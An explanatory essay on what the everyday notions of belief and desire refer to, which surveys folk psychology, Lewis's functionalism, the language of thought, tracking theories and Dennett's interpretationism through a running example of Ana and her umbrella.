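# What the everyday notions of belief and desire refer to

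## What everyday psychology says about belief, desire and perception

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by what they believe, want and perceive, together with the assumptions behind it. Almost everyone is good at it, but philosophers still disagree about what its words stand for. Some think "belief" and "desire" name states inside a person that cause what the person does. Others think the words describe patterns in behaviour, or states that get their meaning from conscious experience, and a few think they name nothing.

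In a simple example, Ana looks out of the window and sees dark clouds, and Ben predicts that she will take an umbrella. He reasons roughly that Ana believes it is going to rain because she has seen the clouds. He also thinks that she wants to stay dry and believes an umbrella will keep the rain off, so he concludes that she will take one unless there is something she wants more. Ben can use the same reasoning in reverse to explain what Ana does. If he meets her on the stairs with an umbrella under her arm, he concludes that she expects rain.

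The prediction fails if any one piece is missing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006), a person who believes that it will rain but likes getting wet has no reason to take an umbrella. The same belief can therefore lead to different acts, depending on what the person wants. The strength of desires matters too, so Ben is assuming that Ana does not care more about keeping her hands free than about staying dry. People also make predictions about other people's predictions without noticing. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, you know that Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party, so you predict that he will stay away. Somebody who knows that you know this, and that you like to keep track of Jay, can predict that you will make this prediction.

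### Attitude, content and fit

Philosophers call states such as believing and wanting propositional attitudes, and they divide each one into a content and an attitude. The content is what the person believes or wants, such as that it will rain. The attitude is the stance the person takes towards that content. The two vary independently. Mendelovici, in *Propositional Attitudes as Self-Ascriptions*, gives the example of Vera, who believes that Santa Claus exists, and Eleni, who wants him to exist. They have different attitudes towards the same content. If Vera also believes that Pegasus exists, she has one attitude towards two contents.

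Belief and desire differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, and it is true or false depending on whether it does. If Ana believed it would rain and the afternoon stays dry, her belief was false and she made a mistake. A desire is satisfied if the world comes to match it. If Ana wants to stay dry and gets soaked, her desire is unsatisfied, but she was not wrong to have it. Ben's prediction needs both a belief and a desire, because a belief about the weather gives Ana no reason to act unless she wants something.

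In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Angela Mendelovici defines belief in a way she takes to follow common usage among philosophers. A person believes that something is so when they have a state that represents it as being so, involves accepting it as true, and is cognitive rather than sensory. The last condition keeps seeing and feeling from counting as believing. The definition leaves open what sort of thing, if anything, meets these conditions, which is a question for a theory of belief.

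Four more terms come up constantly, and the umbrella case supplies most of the examples.

The first is intentionality, the aboutness of mental states. Ana's thought has intentionality because it is about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that intending to do something is only one of many states that have it, and that the word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, with the idea of the mind as a bow aimed at a target. The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. He was puzzled that a mental state can be about something that does not exist. Anyone can admire Sherlock Holmes, for example, although no one can kiss him because he does not exist.

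Phenomenal character is what it is like for someone to be in a conscious state, such as the way the grey sky looks to Ana. Sensations clearly have it, but philosophers dispute whether thoughts have any of their own, beyond that of the images and inner words that come with them.

Mental states can be occurrent or standing. When Ana looks up and thinks "it's going to rain", that thought is occurrent, meaning that it is active at that moment. Her belief that umbrellas keep off rain is a standing state, because she counts as having it even while she is thinking of other things or asleep. It probably never crosses her mind all morning, yet Ben's prediction depends on it. Much of what people attribute to one another is of this standing kind, although philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is present between the times someone thinks the thought.

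Finally, content can be original or derived. Suppose someone retelling a robbery over dinner says that the salt shaker is the getaway car. The salt shaker then stands for the car, but only because the people at the table take it to. Its content is derived because it comes from other states that already have content. Original content doesn't depend on any other contentful state. The diners' thoughts are the natural candidate for original content, but which of their states have it, and why, is one of the main points on which theories of the mind disagree.

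### Seeing that it is raining

Perception words such as "sees that" imply that what follows is true, while belief words don't. If Ben tells a friend that Ana believes it is raining, he can add without contradiction that it isn't. He would contradict himself if he added this after saying that Ana sees that it is raining.

Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that someone who reports that Dick saw that the table is green both attributes to Dick the idea that the table is green and endorses that idea. Sellars compared seeing with two other cases, one in which an object looks red but isn't, and one in which there looks to be a red object but nothing is there. Similarly, Ana might see that it is raining, a neighbour's hose might spray the window and look to her like rain, or she might hallucinate rain. In all three cases she has what is usually called an experience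 as of rain, one in which it seems to be raining, whether or not it is.

The difference hardly matters for predicting what Ana will do in the next minute, because if she takes the experience at face value, she reaches for the umbrella in all three cases. But it matters a good deal for what the words refer to. "Ana sees that it is raining" describes both Ana and the street outside, so it must pick out more than a state of Ana alone. The experience as of rain is the part that could be a state of hers alone.

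### Folk psychology as a theory

Ben has seen Ana's face, the window and perhaps the umbrella, but he has never seen her beliefs. He infers a belief that connects what he has seen. This looks similar to the way a scientist infers a hidden cause from its effects, and many philosophers have thought the similarity is deep. On their view, folk psychology is a theory that posits beliefs and desires, and its laws are principles of the sort Ben relied on: a person who wants some outcome, believes that an action will bring it about, and has no stronger contrary desire will tend to perform the action.

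The idea owes much to a story that Sellars himself called a myth. He imagined ancestors whose language could describe only public objects and their observable properties. He called the language Rylean, after Gilbert Ryle, who had argued that talk of the mind is largely talk of how people behave and would behave. These people can discuss what each other's words mean and whether what someone said is true, but they have no words for thoughts. Then a genius called Jones notices that people act intelligently even when they are silent. To explain this, he proposes that something like speech goes on inside them, and that speaking aloud is its last stage. He limits the comparison by adding that these inner episodes involve no hidden tongue and no inner sounds, though they mean things and are about things, as spoken sentences are. Sellars wrote that they are in people in the way that the impacts of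 molecules are in a gas.

Jones teaches the theory to everyone. At first people apply it to themselves just as they apply it to others, by watching what they do. Jones then trains them to report their thoughts without observing themselves. When Dick announces "I am thinking that it will rain", Jones applauds if Dick's behaviour fits what he said and frowns if it doesn't. Eventually Dick can make such reports fairly reliably. Sellars says that the language of the theory has then "gained a reporting role". For this reason he thought it misleading to call the concept of a thought simply a theoretical one, a qualification that summaries of the story often leave out.

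The story of Jones is fictional, but it shows that people could talk about their minds just as they do now, as if they knew them directly, and still be using a theory. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) point out in *What is folk psychology?* that if "belief" is a term from a theory, a sincere report of one's own beliefs can be wrong, as any application of a theory can. Jones's theory may also be false, in which case all such reports could be wrong.

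One objection is that ordinary people cannot state this theory and do not remember being taught it. The usual reply is that they know it tacitly, as speakers know the grammar of a language whose rules they could not write down. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that "folk psychology" then has two easily confused meanings. It can mean a body of information stored in the head that people use to predict one another, or it can mean the theory implicit in everyday talk about the mind. They also argue that on some readings folk psychology makes no claims, so nobody can refute it. The main rivals of the theory view are simulation theorists, who think that Ben needs no theory of Ana because he can imagine himself in her place and see what he would decide to do.

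Calling folk psychology a theory also leaves open how much it commits people to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) borrows a distinction between heavy-duty and light-duty versions. Ben's reasoning commits him, on a heavy-duty version, to the claim that things inside Ana have contents and cause her to reach for the umbrella, but on a light-duty version only to the claim that she behaves in a way that talk of beliefs and desires captures well enough.

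### Two ways for a word to get its reference

If everyday psychology turned out to be badly wrong, that could mean either that beliefs don't exist or that they exist and people have had mistaken ideas about them. Which is right depends on how the word "belief" comes to refer to something, and philosophers of language have two main accounts of how words do this.

On the first account, speakers associate a description with a word, and the word refers to whatever fits the description, or fits it best. "Jack the Ripper", for example, refers to whoever committed a certain series of murders in London in 1888, or to nobody if no one person committed them. "Belief" seems to work this way too, and its description is a role in prediction. Beliefs are the things that perception gives people and that combine with desires to produce action. The philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into a method for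 defining mental words.

On the second account, someone fixes a word's reference by pointing at a sample, or at the effects of some unknown cause, and later speakers inherit that reference when they learn the word from earlier ones. Speakers can therefore refer to a thing even if everything they believe about it is false, just as people with absurd ideas about Napoleon are still talking about him.

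Michael and MacLeod, in *Applying the Causal Theory of Reference to Intentional Concepts* (2013), show that the falsity of folk psychology would imply that there are no beliefs only if a description fixes what "belief" refers to. They prefer the causal account, and suggest that infants first connect with other minds by following people's gaze, mimicking them and catching their emotions, before having any theory. That is plausible for attention and emotion, but belief is harder to explain this way, because an infant has no obvious way to follow a belief as it can follow a person's gaze.

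Fixing what a word refers to by pointing at examples also has problems, which Michael and MacLeod set out. Chemists once explained burning by a substance they called phlogiston. If "phlogiston" had meant whatever causes burning, it would have referred to oxygen all along, and hardly anyone accepts that. Pointing can also be ambiguous. A sample tiger is also a cat and a mammal, so some description is needed to settle which kind the word refers to. Hensel, in *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach*, makes a related complaint about philosophers who treat "belief" as the name of a natural kind, like "gold" or "tiger". Whenever evidence suggests that nothing in the head has some feature of beliefs, these philosophers can reply that beliefs never needed that feature. If people turn out to hold that Marty loves cheesecake in one part of the brain and that he hates it in another, the reply would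 be that beliefs never had to be consistent. If enough features are given up this way, the claim that beliefs exist has very little content. The complaint seems fair, and it suggests that a state must play at least some of the role everyday psychology gives to beliefs in order to count as one.

"Intentionality" seems to be the term most naturally defined by pointing to an example. Mendelovici uses it for a feature that people notice in their own conscious thoughts and experiences, and are tempted to describe by saying that these are "about" something. The word refers to that feature, whatever it turns out to be. In *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, a review of Mendelovici's 2018 book on intentionality, Woodward describes this approach as a middle way between metaphors such as "directedness", which explain too little, and definitions based on a role in folk psychology, success in action, or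 truth and reference, which assume too much.

The two methods might lead to the same thing. Perhaps the feature that Ana notices in her thought about the rain is also what sends her to the umbrella stand. But nothing guarantees it. A state could guide her hand without having the feature, and a creature that could not act at all might have the feature in abundance. The disagreement would be merely verbal if one side used "belief" for the role and the other used it for the sample. Everyday speakers, however, use a single word for both. Ben says "Ana thinks it's going to rain" in order to predict her, and Ana says "I think it's going to rain" in order to report what has just gone through her mind, and each takes the other to be talking about the same thing. The central question is what that thing is, if there is one. These are the main candidates:

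- Functionalists take the words to name inner states with a certain causal role, so that Ana's belief is whatever state in her the sight of clouds typically produces and, given her desires, typically sends her for an umbrella.
- Representationalists about belief ask for something more definite inside her, a representation with the content that it will rain, which she uses in the way people use beliefs.
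- Interpretationists think that to have a belief is to behave in ways that other people can best make sense of by attributing it.
- Dispositionalists identify the belief with a bundle of dispositions to act, think and feel, such as a readiness to be surprised if the sky clears.
- Eliminativists think that nothing answers to the words, just as nothing answered to "phlogiston".
- Fictionalists treat talk of beliefs as a useful kind of storytelling, whether or not it is literally true.
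- Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that all original content comes from conscious experience, and that any further content Ana's beliefs have derives from it.
- Desire has candidates of its own, among them a disposition to act, a feeling, and a signal of reward in the brain.

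## Functionalism: the words name inner states with a causal role

Functionalists hold that "belief" and "desire" name whatever inner states play the causal role that folk psychology gives to beliefs and desires, regardless of what those states consist of. Similarly, an eye is any organ that lets an animal see, though a human eye and a fly's eye have little else in common. If Ana sees clouds and takes an umbrella, her belief that it will rain is whatever state in her plays the right causal role between the two.

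The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) traces the view to the failure of behaviourism. Behaviourists such as Ryle took "Ana believes it will rain" to mean roughly that Ana tends to take an umbrella, but someone who likes getting wet can believe it will rain and still leave the umbrella at home. A definition of belief therefore has to mention desire, and vice versa, which looks circular.

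### Lewis's method

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, found a way out of the circle, which he introduces with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and describes what each of them did. Nobody in the room has heard these names before, but the story gives them a meaning, because X is whoever did the things the detective says X did. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the story, and no other three people do, then X is Plum. This follows from what the detective meant by "X" and from the facts about Plum.

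Lewis treats folk psychology as a story of this kind. The story consists of platitudes about what causes mental states and what they cause, which everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A toy version might have three:

1. Dark clouds in front of a person's open eyes tend to cause the belief that it will rain.
2. A soaking tends to cause the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief that it will rain and the desire to stay dry together tend to make a person pick up an umbrella.

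Join the three with "and", and call the result T[belief, desire]. Now replace "the belief that it will rain" with the variable x wherever it occurs, and "the desire to stay dry" with y. This gives T[x, y], in which no mental words remain. Finally, put "there is an x and there is a y such that" in front:

∃x ∃y T[x, y]

Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence of the theory, after Frank Ramsey, who invented the technique. It is true if there are two states such that dark clouds tend to cause one of them, a soaking tends to cause the other, and the two together tend to make a person pick up an umbrella. The definition then takes one more step:

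⟨the belief that it will rain, the desire to stay dry⟩ = the only pair ⟨x, y⟩ for which T[x, y] is true

The right-hand side mentions clouds, soakings, umbrellas and causes, but no beliefs or desires, so the definition is not circular. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that Lewis's method removes the mental words from the definitions and keeps the words for inputs and outputs. The method is much like solving two equations together. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 each contain both unknowns, but together they determine that x is 7 and y is 3.

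The word "only" also matters because, on Lewis's account, "belief" and "desire" name nothing unless exactly one assignment of states to x and y fits the theory. If the umbrella platitude were the whole theory, this condition would fail, since the platitude treats the two states alike and would still be true if x and y changed places. The platitudes about the clouds and the soaking distinguish the two states.

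Suppose neuroscientists find that dark clouds cause one state in Ana's brain, that getting soaked causes another, and that the two together make her reach toward the umbrella stand. If no other pair of states has these causes and this effect, it follows that the first state is her belief and the second is her desire, just as it followed that X was Plum.

A realistic theory would need far more platitudes. It could not have a separate variable for every belief, because there are as many possible beliefs as things to believe. Lewis suggests that believing is a single state that relates people to propositions, just as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. The platitudes would then be general, like the principle linking wants, beliefs and actions that Ben used to predict what Ana would do.

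Some of the platitudes are probably false, so Lewis requires a set of states to satisfy only most of them. Similarly, if the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the story as he told it is true of nobody, but "Y" still names the person who went there. In the toy theory, "most" would mean any two of the three platitudes, which is much too easy, because a frown at the clouds and a shiver after the soaking would qualify. Satisfying most of several hundred platitudes is much harder. If no set of states comes close, or if two come equally close, the words name nothing. They would all fail together, because the method defines all the mental words at once.

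Lewis did not think that anyone ever introduced "belief" in this way. He calls Sellars's tale of Jones a myth, but possibly a good one, meaning that mental words may have the meanings they would have if the tale were true. He says he has not tested this. His evidence is that many philosophers have found behaviourism plausible, as they might if the links between mental states and behaviour were part of what the words mean.

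### The state or the role

Functionalists disagree about what "belief" and "desire" refer to. For Lewis, "the belief that it will rain" names the brain state that plays the causal role in humans, and it might name a quite different state in another species. Others take it to name the property of having some state that plays the role. A human and a Martian with very different insides could then share a belief, as functionalists usually want. But if the brain state is enough to move Ana's arm, the property of having such a state seems to cause nothing further. Lewis's view keeps beliefs among the causes of behaviour, but it implies that the human and the Martian are in different mental states.

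The most attractive part of functionalism is that it treats beliefs as causes. Ben thinks that Ana took the umbrella *because* she expected rain. *The Science of Belief* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2022) describes a more surprising example, a study of the opioid painkiller remifentanil. The drug was twice as effective in people who believed they were getting it, and had no effect in people who believed they weren't, even though they were still receiving it. Nobody relieves their own pain by deciding to act as if they had taken a drug. The simplest explanation is that the doctors' words put people into some inner state, and that this state changed the drug's effect.

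### Common sense or science

Lewis is a commonsense functionalist, so his definition of belief includes only what everyone knows about beliefs. Psychofunctionalists think cognitive science has to discover belief's causal role. Porot and Mandelbaum compare belief to gold, which people first recognised by its superficial properties and whose underlying nature chemists discovered later. We likewise pick out beliefs roughly in everyday talk, and experiments then reveal what they are. This fits well with the idea that "belief" gets its reference from samples, while Lewis's method is a detailed version of the description account.

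Each version has a standard problem. Platitudes may be too easy to satisfy. Block worried that something with no mind, such as the economy of Bolivia, might happen to have states that satisfy them. Scientific laws may be too strict, since a creature that acts much as people do would have no beliefs if its memory worked differently in its details. And if the laws look nothing like folk psychology, it is hard to see why the states they describe should be called "beliefs". A psychofunctionalist can reply that creatures with a different psychology have different mental states. That is easier to accept for something like memory decay than for belief, because people attribute beliefs to one another without knowing any cognitive science.

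### Sentences in the head, or maps

Lewis's definition and the comparison with gold leave open what form these inner states take. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in an inner language, which philosophers call the language of thought. On his view, to believe that it will rain is to have a sentence in this language that means that it will rain and plays the right role. For example, the person must be able to draw conclusions from the sentence and use it to work out how to get what they want. The inner language has a grammar, like English and other spoken languages, but is distinct from them. The meaning of a sentence in it depends on the meanings of the sentence's parts.

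Philosophers often express this by saying that the sentence is in the person's "belief box". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend a view of this kind in *Against dispositionalism*, but they dislike the phrase because it suggests that the mind keeps its beliefs in a single place. The metaphor is meant to show that different attitudes can use the same sentence. If Vera believes that Santa Claus exists and Eleni wants him to exist, the same sentence is in Vera's belief box and Eleni's desire box. The causal role makes the state a belief or a desire, and the sentence supplies what is believed or desired.

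Fodor gave two main arguments for inner sentences. The first is that thought is productive. People can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, such as that elephants despise bowling, and this is easy to explain if they build thoughts out of parts they already have. The second is that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can normally also think that the mouse sees the tiger, which would be a strange coincidence if the two thoughts had no parts in common.

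Both arguments show at most that thoughts have parts that people can rearrange, and maps have such parts too. A system of maps that can show the river north of the mountain can also show the mountain north of the river. Several philosophers, including Lewis, have suggested that beliefs are more like maps than like sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief describes a clear advantage of this idea. If someone moves a mountain five kilometres north on a map, its distance from the coast and its direction from the oasis change at once. If they change a sentence about how far the mountain is from the river, every other sentence stays the same until they work out the consequences. People do seem to adjust many beliefs at once without effort.

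People also hold beliefs that contradict each other. Sentences can easily contradict each other, but a single map can't easily show a mountain in two places. It's also hard to draw a map showing that there are some lakes east of the mountain without showing how many there are and where, but easy to write a sentence that leaves those details out.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add experimental evidence that thought uses sentence-like structures. People told to make a pile of the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pile up the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions pick out the same cards, so a picture of the finished pile would presumably look the same. The instructions differ in their wording, and in particular the second contains a negation. In another experiment, people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then a 3 flashed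 up too briefly for them to notice. Afterwards they responded faster to an 8. An 8 shown in the same way did not speed up their response to a 3, although a mere association between the two numbers might well have worked in both directions. These results suggest that some thinking uses sentence-like structures. They leave open whether all beliefs do, and a mind might well use both sentences and maps.

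### How people acquire and change beliefs

Critics long complained that psychofunctionalists could offer only one law of belief, the familiar one that people do what they think will get them what they want. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply with a list of such laws, drawn mostly from social psychology. On their account, people acquire beliefs automatically. Evidence against a belief causes discomfort, and people then change their beliefs in whatever way relieves it. Beliefs grow stronger over time even if the person does nothing with them, and repetition strengthens them further. They also come to mind more easily the more often the person uses them.

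The claim about automatic acquisition is that people believe whatever they read or hear before they can reject it, and that rejecting it takes further effort. Porot and Mandelbaum support this with experiments in which people read statements labelled true or false while under mental strain. Later they tended to remember false statements as true, but not true ones as false. This might only show that people forget the label "false" and then guess. Porot and Mandelbaum answer that people also draw conclusions from the statements and act on them, as they do with their other beliefs.

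The claim about discomfort comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, and its most famous support is an experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*. People spent a long time on a pointless task, turning knobs a quarter turn at a time until they were back where they started. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that the task was fun. Those who got $1 later reported liking the task more than those who got $20. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while people who had lied for $1 had to think badly of themselves or decide that they hadn't really lied, because the task was fun.

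Later researchers usually varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. In a 1983 experiment, Croyle and Cooper studied thirty people who opposed an alcohol ban on their campus. Ten wrote an essay in favour of the ban after being reminded that they were free to refuse, ten wrote one because they were told to, and ten freely wrote against the ban. The people who had freely argued for the ban changed their attitude most. The difference was 2.4 standard deviations, several times the usual effect in social psychology, which is a reason for suspicion in such a small study.

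*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a modified version of the experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. People who argued against their own view ended up with a different attitude from people who wrote a neutral essay, but freedom to refuse made no significant difference. On the dissonance theory, freedom should matter a great deal, because people who had to write the essay have an excuse. Perhaps people who think up arguments for a position persuade themselves a little.

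Psychofunctionalism does not depend on this one law, since its defenders always expected science to correct the details. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely heavily on dissonance to show that there are surprising laws of belief to discover, and that part of their case is now much weaker. The familiar generalisation that people do what they think will get them what they want is better supported.

### What makes a belief about rain be about rain

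A causal role may explain why a state is a belief without explaining why it is a belief about rain. Some functionalists think a more detailed role can explain both. On their view, Ana's state is about rain because its causes and effects match the logical relations between claims about rain and other claims. For example, it leads her to conclude that the streets will be wet, and a forecast of sunshine weakens it.

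The problem is that two people's states can match in all these ways and still be about different things. Suppose Ana has an exact double in another town, and each of them thinks the man next door has left his hose on. They reason the same way and would do the same things, but they are thinking about different men. What goes on inside them is the same, so this difference comes from their surroundings.

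Tracking theories explain content by how inner states track the world. The philosopher Fred Dretske's favourite example was a marine bacterium with tiny magnets inside it. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide it towards magnetic north, which is also downwards, and so away from surface water that contains too much oxygen for it. Dretske held that an organism represents that something is so if it has a part whose job is to enter a certain state only when that thing is so, and the part is in that state. Error is possible because a part can fail to do its job. If someone moved the bacterium to the southern hemisphere, its magnets would lead it up towards the oxygen, and it would misrepresent where the safe water was.

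Dretske did not think that bacteria have beliefs. He thought that a creature with beliefs needs many such systems, some of them learned, working together to guide what it does. Ruth Millikan has a similar theory, in which the function of an inner state depends on how states of that kind helped the creature's ancestors survive.

It is hard to tell from these theories exactly what a state represents. The bacterium's magnets track magnetic north, deep water and low oxygen, and it isn't obvious which of these they represent. Ana's case raises a related difficulty called the disjunction problem. Spray from the neighbour's hose can put her in the same state as rain does, so why does the state mean that it is raining, rather than that there is either rain or hose spray? Dretske would answer that the state's job is to detect rain, but then he needs an account of jobs precise enough to rule out the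 alternative. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy of mind blog, reports that some philosophers think nobody has solved this problem, but says that tracking theories have made important progress.

A functionalist can accept a tracking theory by counting the rain itself, as well as its effects on Ana's eyes, among the causes that define the role. Lewis had a different answer. As Stalnaker (2004) summarises it in *Lewis on Intentionality*, the right interpretation of a person's whole theory of the world is roughly the one that comes closest to making that theory true.

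### Mrs T

The other main objection is that what someone believes seems to depend on what else they believe. Stephen Stich gives the example of Mrs T, who had worked for his family, in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983). The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 shocked her as a young woman, and she often talked about it. In old age she lost her memory. Shortly before her death, when asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still say that he was assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was. Almost everyone Stich asked was sure that she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated.

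Stich argues that many functionalists have to say Mrs T still believed that McKinley was assassinated. He supposes that she lost only memories and could reason as well as ever. The inner sentence "McKinley was assassinated" would then still have all its old causal powers. If someone gave her back the belief that assassinated people die, she would conclude at once that McKinley was dead. So if a belief's identity depends on what it would do in combination with other beliefs, she had the same belief as before.

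Functionalists had a good reason for looking at what a state would do. That reason counts against the obvious repair, which is to go by what the state actually does in Mrs T now (almost nothing). Stich imagines Otto, who believes that all men are mortal but has never heard of Socrates. Otto has never concluded that Socrates was mortal, but nobody would say that his belief therefore differs from that of people who have. If every such difference counted, no two people would ever believe the same thing, and Ben could not use what he knows about people who expect rain to predict what Ana will do.

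Fodor, by contrast, held that having one concept never requires having any other, as Stainton and Viger (2000) report in *Review of Concepts*. On that view, Mrs T may still have the concept of assassination, and so the belief, even though she can do hardly anything with it. A tracking theory could explain how, since a state might keep the function of representing assassinations after the person has forgotten what they are. Bilgrami points out in *Reference and Naturalism* that, on Fodor's view, someone could in principle have a single belief and no others. Few people would say that Mrs T still has the belief, and if "belief" is an everyday word, their judgement has some weight.

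A less drastic reply is that people can share a belief to different degrees. One of Stich's own examples supports this. Suppose that future scientists, with a very different theory of hydrogen, say that the Hindenburg airship exploded because it was full of hydrogen. Asked whether these scientists believe the same thing as people who say this today, most people want to answer both yes and no. Lewis's allowance for near misses suggests that a functionalist could make sense of this by considering how much of the usual role a state still plays. Ben's predictions need only a rough match between Ana and other people who expect rain. Otto's belief about mortality matches other people's closely, the scientists' belief matches in part, and Mrs T has kept little more than the words.

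## Interpretationism: the words describe patterns in behaviour

According to interpretationists, Ana believes it will rain if the best interpretation of everything she does and would do includes that belief. The same goes for her desires. Unlike functionalists, interpretationists don't require any state inside her to play the role of the belief.

Interpretationists' strongest argument comes from how people attribute beliefs in practice. Ben attributes beliefs to Ana without ever having looked inside her head, and he doesn't feel that he is missing any evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, although nobody knows what he is made of. If a surgeon later found something very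 unlike a brain inside Rudolfo, his clients would hardly conclude that he had never had beliefs about tax. On this view, what is inside a believer matters only because it produces the behaviour.

Behaviourists said something similar, but they tried to define each belief without mentioning desires. Interpretationists avoid that mistake by attributing a whole set of beliefs and desires to a person at once and testing the set against all of the person's behaviour.

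### Three stances

The best-known interpretationist is the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and leave your knight where the computer could take it, though taking the knight would eventually lose the computer a rook.

- From the physical stance, you would work out from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics what will appear on the screen. This always works in principle, but nobody could do it in time for the next move.
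- From the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume that the machine works as its designers intended. With a copy of the program, you could follow the instructions step by step. People use the same stance when they predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
- From the intentional stance, you treat the computer as a rational agent that knows the position and wants to win. You predict that it will leave the knight alone, because it can see that it would lose the rook.

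A decent player can make the last prediction in seconds, but it is the riskiest because the program may play badly. It is also useless if the circuits are damaged.

Ben takes the intentional stance towards Ana all the time. Dennett's basic rule is to attribute the beliefs and desires that the agent ought to have. Roughly, Ana ought to believe the truths that bear on her interests and that she has had the chance to learn. She has been looking at the clouds, so she knows about them, but she probably doesn't know what proportion of the people in the street wear glasses. She ought to want ordinary things such as comfort and the absence of pain. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool usually believes, correctly, that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

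Dennett argues that the intentional stance is more than a shortcut for creatures who can't do the physics. He imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth. A Martian and a human listen while Mrs Gardner talks on the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts this too, but only after calculating such things as how the car will brake at a crossing five miles away. To the Martian, the human's success would look like magic. The Martians would also fail to notice that a stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and voice, and that the effect on the market is about the same each time. Dennett concludes that human behaviour contains patterns that physics alone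 would not show them. How well the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though people can choose whether to adopt it.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, says more exactly what the Martians would miss. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He takes the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one with no such shorter description.

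Dennett's own example is a set of pictures, each made of 900 black and white dots. The same program printed them all, in bars of ten black dots and ten white dots, with different amounts of random noise. A smaller case shows how the counting works. Suppose Ben records whether Ana takes her umbrella on each of 64 mornings, and wants to send the record to a friend who already knows the dates and the weather. Listing every morning takes 64 bits, one yes or no for each. He could instead send a rule and list the exceptions. Each exception takes six bits, because six yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one morning from 64. Suppose that stating the simple rule and the number of exceptions takes 20 bits, and that adding "but never on Sundays" takes another 12.

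| What Ben sends | Rule | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every morning, one by one | none | none | 64 bits |
| "She takes it when it's cloudy" | 20 bits | 6 × 6 = 36 bits | 56 bits |
| "She takes it when it's cloudy, but never on Sundays" | 32 bits | 1 × 6 = 6 bits | 38 bits |

Both rules take fewer bits than the list, so both describe real patterns. If the simple rule had eight exceptions, it would take 68 bits and would no longer be shorter than the list, at least in this code. If Ana decided by tossing a coin, we couldn't expect any rule to save bits.

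The longer rule is better for sending an exact copy, but people who predict each other rarely need one, and Ben may prefer to leave out the exceptions and accept some mistakes. The simple rule then takes 20 bits and is right on 58 mornings out of 64, or about 91 per cent of the time. The longer one takes 32 bits and is right about 98 per cent of the time. Dennett imagines two gamblers who bet on the same series, Jones using a simple rule and Brown a complicated one. Both can get rich if they allow for their errors when they choose the odds, and Jones may even do better, because his rule is easier to apply and he can make more bets. Which rule to use depends on how serious the mistakes are and how much effort the predictor can put in.

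On this view, folk psychology is a very short description of behaviour with a modest error rate. Dennett shows how much calculation it can save with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of patterns on a grid of about ten trillion cells. Anyone patient enough could predict the grid perfectly by applying the rule to each cell. But someone who realised that the computer was playing chess could often predict the outcome of hundreds of thousands of steps by working out White's best move.

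A real pattern in behaviour doesn't have to come from a matching pattern in the brain. Dennett printed a second set of bars by a different process, scattering dots more thickly in some places than in others and then repeatedly changing small groups of dots to whichever colour was in the majority. Fairly sharp edges appeared where there had been none. Beliefs might get their sharp outlines in a similar way, partly from language. A customer who asks for some baked beans has no particular number in mind, but people often have to put what they want or think into words that are more exact than the state they were in. Even so, in 1981 Dennett expected some loose version of the language of thought to prove correct. He objected to the idea that it had to be correct for people to have beliefs.

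Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A ring's centre of gravity is in the empty space in the middle, so cutting up the ring would not reveal it. Its location is still a fact about the ring, and it helps to predict when the ring will tip over. Dennett thinks beliefs are real in this sense. They are abstract, but statements about them can be true or false, and they summarise something that is really there. He contrasts them with the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. Fictionalists make a weaker claim than Dennett, treating talk of beliefs as useful storytelling.

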